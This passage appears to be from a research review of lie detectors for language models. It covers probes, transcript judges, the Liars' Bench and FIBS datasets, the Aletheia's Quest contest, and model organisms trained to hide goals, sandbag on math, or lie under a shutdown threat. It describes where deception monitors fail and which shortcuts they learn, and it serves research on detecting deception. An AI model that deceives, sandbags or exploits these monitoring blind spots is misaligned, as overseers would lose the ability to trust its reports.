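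The second stage shows that domain-specific information remains after the general directions are removed, but some of that information may not concern truth. A language model generated most of the true and false statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading cues. For example, if false statements about fiction tend to contain a particular kind of substitution, a probe could learn a direction that detects the substitution. That direction would be specific to fiction but would not help detect lies.

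They then used LEACE to look for directions between these extremes. They erased the difference between true and false statements in one domain and retrained probes on the others. The new probes were still almost perfect on their own data but failed on some other domains, and the erased domain determined which ones. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, most of the shared information was common to groups of three to six domains. Truth in these activations therefore looks more like a set of overlapping directions than one general direction plus a specific one for each domain.

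### Detection and steering

A direction that predicts lying does not necessarily cause it. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs. They measured how much steering changed the probability of the right answer relative to a plausible wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised this relative probability by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

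These effects are small, and the test concerned factual knowledge rather than lying. Most of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, which gave them an advantage. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. This is evidence that directions learned from facts steer factual answers better, but it is still unclear which directions would steer a model away from deception. Luikham also found that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

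A monitor only has to detect lies, so it can use a direction that doesn't affect the model's answers. But such a direction may be a by-product of how the model lies in the training scenarios, in which case the model could lie in a new scenario without producing it.

### Keeping only the components that transfer

The general directions in that experiment came from training on many domains. Yoo and Skapars, in work presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for transferable directions using training data from one domain. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a reason to lie. The target datasets covered a simulated trader's report on its own insider trading, its later denial of that trading when questioned, and deliberate underperformance on tests.

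Yoo and Skapars first found the principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and looked for a subset that would transfer. In one version, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labeled target examples, while still learning the probe's weights from the role-playing data. This selected between 8 and 15 components on average.

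A monitor's developer wouldn't have those target labels, so the second version used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose the components. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder targets.

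| Probe | Uses target labels? | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by target AUROC | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | To learn the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

When target labels guided the choice of components, a probe trained on role-playing performed nearly as well as one trained on the target itself. When GPT-5-mini chose the components, the probe achieved 78% of the label-guided improvement on the insider trading report but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. The choice made little difference on the third target, the trader's denial, because the original probe already scored 0.874.

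The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred, and a probe restricted to them did no better on the new data than the original. Keeping the components with the most variance also worked badly on the two harder targets. The activations contained the information needed for transfer, but the training labels did not distinguish it from cues peculiar to role-playing.

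According to GPT-5-mini's description, one component that helped on two targets contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. This might explain why the method worked better on insider trading, where the model has something to deny, than on deliberate underperformance, where it gives wrong answers. A monitor built on such components could miss lies that don't involve denial or deflection.

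The descriptions are also only partly reliable as a guide. Another component that helped on two targets received a rating of 3 because GPT-5-mini described it as mainly separating talk of medical leave from talk of project deadlines. Either the description missed something more general or the component helped for reasons unrelated to deception. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing any component changes the model's behavior, and they used only one model and one training dataset.

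## How lie detectors transfer to unseen kinds of lie

The lies a detector is used on can differ from the lies it was trained on in type, format and motive as well as subject. Suppose a developer trains a detector on one-sentence lies about a company's debts, which a model told because its prompt instructed it to. A lie about a medicine would change the subject, and leaving a debt out of a summary instead of denying it would change the type. A lie early in a long conversation would change the format, and a lie that a model told to avoid being shut down would change the motive. A detector can work despite one of these changes and fail on another, but many published tests make several changes at once.

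### Early truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell tested whether one of the first probes for truth worked on subjects it hadn't been trained on. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for five of these subjects and tested them on the sixth. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann call the accuracy fairly impressive. Their own version of the probes, on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, also did well on unfamiliar subjects.

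Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They left scientific facts out of the training data and tested the probes on negated scientific facts, then did the same with companies. Five of the six probes were less accurate than guessing. A probe that had learned which words go together would make this error, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" appear together in both versions.

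This test changed both the subject and the form of the sentences. In a follow-up, the training data included the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did poorly on negated facts, so the unfamiliar subject can't have been the main problem. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these alternatives but probably not all, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also commonly believed.

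They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe to assign a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. On LLaMA 30B, the probes met these conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Neither condition refers to truth, so a probe can meet both by tracking any property that reverses between a statement and its negation, such as whether the sentence contains the word "not".

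Probes can handle negation. Marks and Tegmark's probes, described earlier, transferred to negated statements on a new subject and easily beat a classifier given only the wording. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* reports no content-only baseline.

### Longer conversations and unfamiliar styles

A new subject caused little trouble for detectors in these experiments or in *Rift*, where all the lies shared a template, but a new format can cause much more. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into conversations. The short conversations ended with the assistant's statement, while the longer ones continued with unrelated small talk.

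The researchers held out one topic at a time, so their tests changed the subject as well as the format. They did not vary the type of lie or the motive, because they wrote the conversations themselves and the model never chose to say anything false. On two 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations about unfamiliar topics. Both these probes and probes trained on short conversations did very poorly on the longer conversations.

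These probes read only the activations at the last token, which may contain little information about a falsehood several sentences earlier. Ending each conversation with a fixed request that asked the model whether the conversation contained lies greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from ending every conversation the same way. However, the researchers also subtracted the average activations for each topic and format, which a monitor can't do when it receives a single conversation of an unknown kind.

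Averaging over the whole reply would make a probe depend less on the last token, but long inputs are a more general problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes for detecting misuse, rather than lies, also generalize poorly from short inputs to long ones.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) changed the style instead of the length. It tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. On factual questions preceded by an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On eight other styles, such as pirate talk, academic prose and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. Training on four of these styles raised the averages on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively.

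The retrained probes depended less on style, but they may have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Between 29% and 41% of the replies labeled deceptive may have been correct answers from a model that disobeyed the instruction. A probe that responded only to false answers couldn't separate those replies from honest ones, so its AUROC would be at most about 0.80 to 0.86. The retrained probes scored 0.998, which suggests that they were detecting the instruction.

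The study's text-only baseline scored below 0.5 on the 12-billion-parameter model. A classifier that used the instructions would have scored close to 1, so the baseline evidently used something else. The baseline therefore can't rule out the instruction as a cue.

Probes also transferred poorly between factual answers, role-play and questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, and using a different layer did not fix this. The study concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variation scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe using five directions scored above 0.90. But a linear probe on five directions still computes one weighted sum, so a single direction was enough within each dataset, though it was not the one with the most variation. The poor transfer is better evidence that different kinds of deception have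 different directions.

### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks (2025), contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) explain that the lies vary in the model's reason for lying and in whether the belief it lies about concerns the world, the model itself or something in the conversation. This second distinction is broader than one between subjects such as finance and medicine.

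| Dataset | What leads to the lie | What the lie is about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | An instruction to deceive | Facts about the world |
| Convincing game | An instruction to convince the user of something | The model itself, such as whether it is human |
| Harm-pressure choice | A harmful request | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | A harmful request | Whether the model knows such an answer |
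| Insider trading | The model's own misconduct | Its trading |
| Gender secret | Training to keep a secret | Whether the model knows the user's gender |
| Soft trigger | Training to answer falsely when a trigger appears | The user's question |

Al Zami and colleagues report that one of the benchmark's detectors, a probe trained on instruction pairs, had balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets. The probe averaged the activations over the reply, and its threshold flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. A language-model judge that read the transcripts did best overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of hazardous knowledge. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected those lies.

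The probe described earlier scored 0.12 on these denials. That score could come almost entirely from the probe treating denials as honest. Al Zami and colleagues found that on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916, because nearly all the lies are denials and most honest replies are not. A probe that used this cue in reverse would score 0.084.

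Moustafa and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that the activations behind a false denial are the reverse of those behind an invented fact. They got similar scores when they trained probes on the benchmark's usual training examples and 1,000 replies from DolusChat. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small, the 24-billion-parameter model. Its last column is for a probe trained on half of each test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

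| Test dataset | Linear probe, earlier layer | Linear probe, later layer | Trained on the same dataset, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues did not report a content-only baseline, so the high scores in the last column don't show that the activations contain a sign of deception. If the wording is as informative for Mistral as for Llama, a probe could come close to 0.95 on the false denials by learning which words to look for.

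The best layer depended on the dataset, and more complex probes helped only occasionally. Moustafa and colleagues also varied the type of lie in the training data. At the later layer, training on fabrications worked best for the convincing game, while training on omissions worked best for both harm-pressure datasets. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best choice. They didn't test these differences for significance, so some may be noise. The test datasets also differed from DolusChat in subject, format and motive, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the failures.

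Moustafa and colleagues suggest training a specialized probe for each context and choosing between them automatically. Natarajan and colleagues' tests of targeted probes give this idea some support. But the system would have to recognize the kind of deception before choosing a probe, which may be no easier than detecting an unfamiliar lie.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes on Liars' Bench, varying how many of the model's layers the probes could read. Reading more layers did not always improve detection of unfamiliar types of lie, but making the probe larger continued to help. Each additional layer may provide useful information, but it also provides more features that happen to correlate with the training labels.

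Al Zami and colleagues built a lie detector without training on labeled lies. They took a model's average activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracted its average activations while it played honest ones. At the middle layer, this role-play direction transferred across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models, but it failed on Qwen. Training probes on several datasets at once removed most of this advantage. Excluding the false denials, a probe trained this way on Llama scored 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the role-play direction. When they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

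Some of the labels in Liars' Bench are disputable. EleutherAI, a research organization, cites a reply in which the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although it would hardly mislead anyone. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found incorrect labels in the harm-pressure data and question whether models trained to lie always hold the beliefs they contradict. A detector's low score can therefore be partly due to the labels.

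### Fine-tuning on the model's own lies

One possible reason for these failures is that detectors often learn from off-policy lies, which the monitored model did not write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting about 200,000 labeled examples, mostly from models' own replies in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with access to the correct answers, and this review changed about 25% of the labels.

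The settings differed in motive and type of lie. In one, a prompt warned a chess-playing model that it would be shut down permanently if its rating rose too high, and the model had to choose between a winning move and a worse one. In another, examples taught the model that a star marked the right option. The model then chose a wrong option that had a star and justified it without mentioning the star. Other settings involved public relations, agreeing with a mistaken user and denying an ability.

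Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, adjusting the models' own weights instead of training a separate probe. They trained the models on half of the lie types to answer "Did you lie?" with "A" for yes or "B" for no. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the models before fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap.

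A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability also worked on deliberate chess mistakes, and detectors for one form of sycophancy worked on others. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the category of lie did, based on the overall pattern of results rather than a measure of similarity. These examples could support either explanation, because claimed inability and deliberate chess mistakes are both sandbagging, while factual lies and role-play are separate categories.

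The test data contained different types of lie from the training data, and usually differed in motive, subject and format as well. Hopkins and colleagues report no content-only baseline. One would be useful because, in their printed examples, the honest reply usually follows a neutral prompt and the lie follows pressure or a misleading cue, so a detector could do well by recognizing the prompt.

The other reason is that the settings produced lies at very different rates. Every model lied more than 76% of the time in the sandbagging settings, but less than about 32% of the time in the sycophancy settings. If a dataset combined equal numbers of replies from a setting with 76% lies and one with 32%, a rule that recognized only the setting would have an AUROC of 0.72. Hopkins and colleagues balanced the numbers of lies and truths, but this removes the cue only if the numbers are equal within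 each setting.

Combining more lie types in training did not improve transfer. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar agent tasks kept improving up to about 153,000 training examples. They used the same 28 families of data throughout, so their result concerns the number of examples rather than their variety.

### Why large models did better without training

Hopkins and colleagues also gave models a transcript and asked whether it contained a lie. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the lie and the wording of the request, and smaller models were near chance. Models did better when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves, possibly because a model playing a character avoids breaking character to admit a lie.

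However, GPT-5 produced the labels, so Qwen's high score may partly reflect agreement between two language models about what counts as a lie. GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's from 60% of the time on games to 100% on sycophancy, with only about ten examples per category.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for why the fine-tuned detectors transferred so badly. One is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. In the setting with stars, the process that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and training could not teach it to report that influence. The better results from questions about another AI fit this explanation, since a judge can look for the star in the transcript.

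Some of the supposed lies may also be automatic responses to a cue. A model unsure of an answer may agree with a user because of how the user phrased the question, without trying to mislead. The labels were particularly unstable when models judged statements presented as their own, and 46% of those labels changed after GPT-5's review. A detector trained on such cases may learn only to recognize agreement.

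The remaining explanation is that the prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may temporarily treat the company's account as true. If so, it isn't lying when it contradicts its neutral answer, and a detector would learn to recognize the change of context.

All three explanations imply that some training labels describe something other than lying. They apply less well when a model clearly knows the truth and denies it, as in the direct contradictions that Hopkins and colleagues took from MASK. If detectors trained only on such well-verified lies still failed to transfer, shortcuts in the prompts and wording would be a more likely cause than the labels.

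### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, compared both approaches on the same data. Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran the contest, and 19 teams submitted detectors for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families. During the contest, teams could see their scores on two datasets, Iris and Notus, but not the data. The table averages the AUROCs that EleutherAI, one of the entrants, reports for the three families.

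| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' judge, which reads the transcript | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organizers' probe, averaged over the reply | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Organizers' probe on a follow-up question | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| EleutherAI's judge | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's judge with internal signals | 0.987 | 0.903 |

No detector supplied by the organizers transferred well from Iris to Notus. Because the datasets were secret, the drop can't be traced to a change of subject, lie type, format or motive. Iris was evidently easy to solve from the text, but the judge could compare each claim with the facts, so its result isn't a content-only baseline.

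EleutherAI improved its judge by dividing the task into steps. A small language model first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then listed the factual claims in that reply and judged whether the reply was deceptive. EleutherAI asked for the verdict twice, with the options in a different order, to reduce any bias toward the first option. It refined the method over several weeks using its scores on Iris and Notus, so the results show that the method suits those two datasets but don't show that it would transfer to a new one.

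The final ranking used ten datasets that the teams had not been scored on. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner among detectors with access to the models' internals relied on the suspect model's judgment of its own transcript. Their combination of a role-play direction and a knowledge direction would have ranked 16th of 30, behind a supervised probe.

After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on datasets covering a range of behavior, including factual lies, secrets, sandbagging and agents' actions. Every probe did very well on some datasets, but each also ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one, by a statistically significant margin. The datasets differed in subject, lie type, format and motive, so the reversals can't be traced to a single cause. EleutherAI's final entry used only one probe, and only when a transcript included tool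 use and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

Judges have their own shortcut, which EleutherAI demonstrated with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of them correctly all five times and the other half incorrectly every time. EleutherAI paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," so the wording gave no clue about which replies were lies. The reply was a lie only for the questions that Gemma could answer. Three judges still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

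The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. One judge's ability to answer a question correctly predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, better than any of the judges' verdicts. This works because language models learn from similar text and tend to know the same facts. It doesn't help when a model lies about something only it could know, and the judges did no better than chance on denials about the model itself.

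## Identical words, different beliefs

In EleutherAI's trivia test, every reply was the same, but the questions still helped the judges guess which facts Gemma knew. A matched-words test removes that clue by using the same question and answer in the deceptive and honest cases, so that only the speaker's belief differs. Any classifier that relies only on subject, wording or format gives both cases the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Fact-checking doesn't help either if the answer is about the model itself, because no public source records whether a particular model has a secret goal.

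*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model of this kind. Researchers trained it to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a question about physics, and to deny having any such goal. It denies the goal convincingly under questioning but admits it when given a password, which the researchers take as evidence that the model knows about the goal. This isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to recite an admission when given the password without drawing on that knowledge when it denies the goal.

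The main difficulty with matched-words tests is that nothing in the text distinguishes the lie from the honest answer, so the researcher needs some other way to find out what the model believes.

### Thirteen models that reason about their secrets

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known bad behavior) and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about its own behavior. The ordinary version falsely confessed 17% to 27% of the time when asked yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar behavior.

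The researchers therefore trained 13 organisms of their own, using seven designs and two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One design assumes the user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does, but replies that it has no such information. Other designs invent citations about AI safety, or do badly at math in English but not in other languages.

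To make each organism, the researchers described the behavior in a system prompt and collected the base model's replies to about 2,000 questions. Another language model made small edits to the replies and their reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the edited text without the system prompt. This trains the reasoning along with the answers, so a statement such as "I know the user is female" could be a memorized script. To check for this, the researchers set new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% to 78% of these tasks.

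Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The table gives their median balanced accuracy on the organisms.

| Detector | What it uses | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | The written reasoning and the answer | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

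The last three detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies told by the same base models before this training. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. High scores on prompted lies, even from very large models, are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on lies that come from training.

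The judge had an advantage because the researchers had verified the organisms' beliefs by reading the same reasoning that the judge used. An organism whose reasoning did not reveal its belief would not have qualified for the test. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias but say it is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

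The other detectors could have failed because of the kind of lie or because of the fine-tuning. To separate these causes, the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still failed, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it.

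While replicating the Apollo probe's original results, Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught, at a 1% false-positive rate, from at least 96% to 73.2%.

### How the FIBS dataset limits shortcuts

Hollinsworth and colleagues had much better results on seven of these organisms. They trained their probes on Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in subject or format. Half of the transcripts end in a falsehood.

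Nineteen families start from a conversation, usually taken from an existing dataset, and add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?" and a reply. The label depends only on this final reply, which may honestly confess to a lie or falsely retract an honest answer. Most families contain equal numbers of all four combinations of honest or dishonest earlier answers and final replies, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing a conversation in which someone has lied. Five more families come from games such as Werewolf and from conversations in which pressure or an assumed persona leads the model to lie. The last four cover special cases such as misreported tool results and very long documents.

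The dataset limits several other shortcuts:

- Every family has as many falsehoods as honest replies, so recognizing the source dataset gives no advantage.
- The researchers removed transcripts from each family until the length of the reply and the number of messages were nearly unrelated to the label.
- Families containing replies that a model wrote in the conversation itself also contain replies written under other conditions, so that this difference does not reveal the label.
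- In 39,250 transcripts the final reply is fixed text, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is true in some conversations and false in others.

Some shortcuts probably remain. In the 19 follow-up families, a model wrote most of the replies under a hidden instruction that the researchers then deleted. Honest replies after honest answers were the exception because they needed no instruction. Leaving aside the fixed replies, a rule that detected the effects of a hidden instruction would flag all the falsehoods and half the honest replies in a family with all four combinations, giving an AUROC of 0.75. Writing style could also be a cue, since two versions of Gemma 3 27B wrote 47% of the replies and most of the falsehoods that followed hidden instructions. Neither cue can explain a good result on the organisms, which wrote their own denials without a hidden instruction.

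The labels are fairly consistent. Four language models had to agree with each one, and a check by a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, put the error rate at 0.74%. The check tests whether the final reply conflicts with the conversation or with known facts, which is not quite the same as testing whether the monitored model believes the reply.

Adding more transcripts kept improving the probes' performance on agent tasks. A separate experiment held the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families. With 6,000 transcripts, using more families sometimes helped, mostly compared with using just one. With 15,000, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. This is surprising because researchers often recommend diverse training data, but the experiment tested only whether probes could spot agents working on hidden side tasks. Detecting lies about a model's own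 goals may require more variety.

In two agent benchmarks with such side tasks, the best probes slightly outperformed the best monitors that read only the agents' actions, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 compared with 0.977 and 0.976.

### Subtracting the effect of the context

A probe may give a high score to any reply in a conversation about fraud, whether or not the reply is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem with a contrast score. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of the conversation, insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer, and calculate

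contrast = s(Yes) − s(No)

where s is the probe's score. Suppose the conversation adds an amount c to the score regardless of the answer, and a false answer adds d. If the model lied earlier, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so the contrast is (c + d) − c = d. If the model was honest, the contrast is c − (c + d) = −d. The effect of the conversation disappears in both cases. If the word "Yes" itself raises the score, it raises every contrast by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

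The cancellation is exact only if these effects are additive, and they may not be for the axial probe, the most complex of the four in the study. It is a small neural network with about 7 million parameters that combines activations from six layers and from every token in the last question and reply, so the conversation can also change the size of d. In practice, zero isn't a reliable dividing line. Hollinsworth and colleagues print one lie from each of the seven organisms, and five of these lies have a negative contrast. A developer would therefore need to set a threshold using honest answers from the same model.

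### The same denial from two models

For a test with matched words, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an eighth organism, bird-labs. When users ask about graphics processors, it steers them toward renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and it denies having this goal. It is the lying model in the pair described earlier. With the organisms' reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the pair's matching denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on material like its training data, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The researchers describe the transcripts as structurally identical, which may allow for small differences in phrasing.

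The two organisms were fine-tuned separately, so they differ in more than this belief. Lin and colleagues' sandbagging probes learned to recognize which model wrote a text. That can't have happened in the same way here, because FIBS contains no transcripts from either organism. But fine-tuning changes activations in many ways, and with only two models, an unrelated change could raise the liar's scores by chance.

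The researchers ruled out this possibility by comparing each organism's lies about its own goal with its truthful denials of having the other organisms' goals. The table gives the results for the axial probe.

| Organism | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| Secretly promotes animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
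| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Does badly at math in English | 0.63 | 5% |

In this comparison the questions differ, because the lies are about one goal and the honest denials are about others. A probe that scored only the question might give high scores to questions about citations. This would help with the organism that invents citations but hurt with the others, which answer the same questions with honest denials. A score based only on the question would therefore average about 0.5 across the organisms, but the actual average is 0.87.

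An organism has also practiced denying its goal during training, so a probe might detect that an answer is practiced instead of that it is false. The organism bird-labs helps test this because it has its goal only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. When the prompt says the user is on the free tier, it behaves normally. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to questions about graphics processors with the enterprise prompt and in none with the free-tier prompt, but it denied having the goal with both. It had practiced both denials, because its training included questions about hidden goals under both prompts.

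At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. This is the best evidence in the study that the score depends on what the model believes, because the two conditions differed only in one line of the system prompt. Still, the free-tier denials scored higher than the model's other honest answers about 75% of the time, so something besides lying must raise the score when the question is about Bird Labs.

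The probe might also be detecting that the goal is active, whether or not the model is lying about it. Testing the probe on the admissions that bird-labs makes when given its password could help settle this. The goal is active in those cases but the answers are honest, so a probe for lying should give them low scores.

A simpler method did about as well as the axial probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and measured how much more probability it assigned to an admission than to a denial. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms, the same as the probe. A model can therefore lean toward admitting a lie even when it answers with a denial, and in this test the probe revealed little beyond that leaning.

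Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two more tests in which the transcript alone doesn't determine whether the model is lying. In one, they chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times, then told it that the answer key marked a particular option. Sometimes the model argued for the marked option even though it had never chosen it before, and didn't mention the key. The researchers then inserted a reply claiming that the model would have given the same answer anyway. In the other test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. The axial probe was nearly perfect on both tests for most of the larger models. But the lies and the honest answers made different claims, so a well-informed reader could have caught many of the lies from the text.

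### The math sandbagger

The probe did worst on the organism that deliberately does badly at math. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not fully believe it has this goal. In its reasoning, it tends to say it is trained to underperform, whereas the gender organisms say they know the user's gender.

They tested this idea with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80, and caught only 6% of its lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. The researchers then put a math question and the organism's own answer earlier in the conversation, to give it an example of its own behavior. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

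The probe may instead have reacted to the wrong answers that came before the lies, and not to the denials themselves. In the new transcripts, each lie followed a deliberately wrong answer, while the honest denials followed ordinary answers to other questions. The transcripts also no longer met the matched-words standard, because a reader who could do the math would see evidence of the lie in the wrong answer.

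Circular reasoning is a risk here too. The labels came from the organism's reasoning, which included statements that it underperforms and has to deny doing so. If researchers trust this evidence when the probe agrees with it and doubt it when the probe disagrees, no result can count against the probe. The oracle makes the doubt more reasonable, and it reads all 64 of the organism's layers, whereas the probe reads six. But both depend on the organism's activations in the same conversations, so they could miss the same things.

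### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe, used without a follow-up question, with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven organisms the two had in common.

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about which country a city is in | FIBS, mostly written by other models |
| Activations | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens in the last question and reply |
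| Follow-up question | Asks whether the model lied, and reads its answer | None |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other organisms' goals |
| AUROC, gender organisms | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, math sandbagger | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median AUROC, all seven | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The structure of the probe seems to explain much of the gap. When the researchers trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The probe at the worst layer was no better than the Did-You-Lie probe. The different data, questions and honest examples account for at most about 0.11 of the 0.19 gap, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

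The axial probe also used activations from the organism's reasoning, which contains the secret in plain text. When the reasoning was removed and the follow-up question added, the probe's average for the two gender organisms fell from 0.95 to 0.82. The higher figure therefore partly measures whether a probe can detect a contradiction between an answer and the reasoning just before it, which is much easier than detecting a belief that appears nowhere in the text.

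The difference in measures matters less. The Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.65 in the earlier study was balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so a badly chosen threshold probably explains little of the low figure.

The studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that simple probes lose much of their accuracy when training has instilled the lie. More complex probes do better, but at a false-positive rate of 2%, the axial probe still caught fewer than half the lies from most model organisms. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, and the later results don't overturn that conclusion.

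### Are the labels right?

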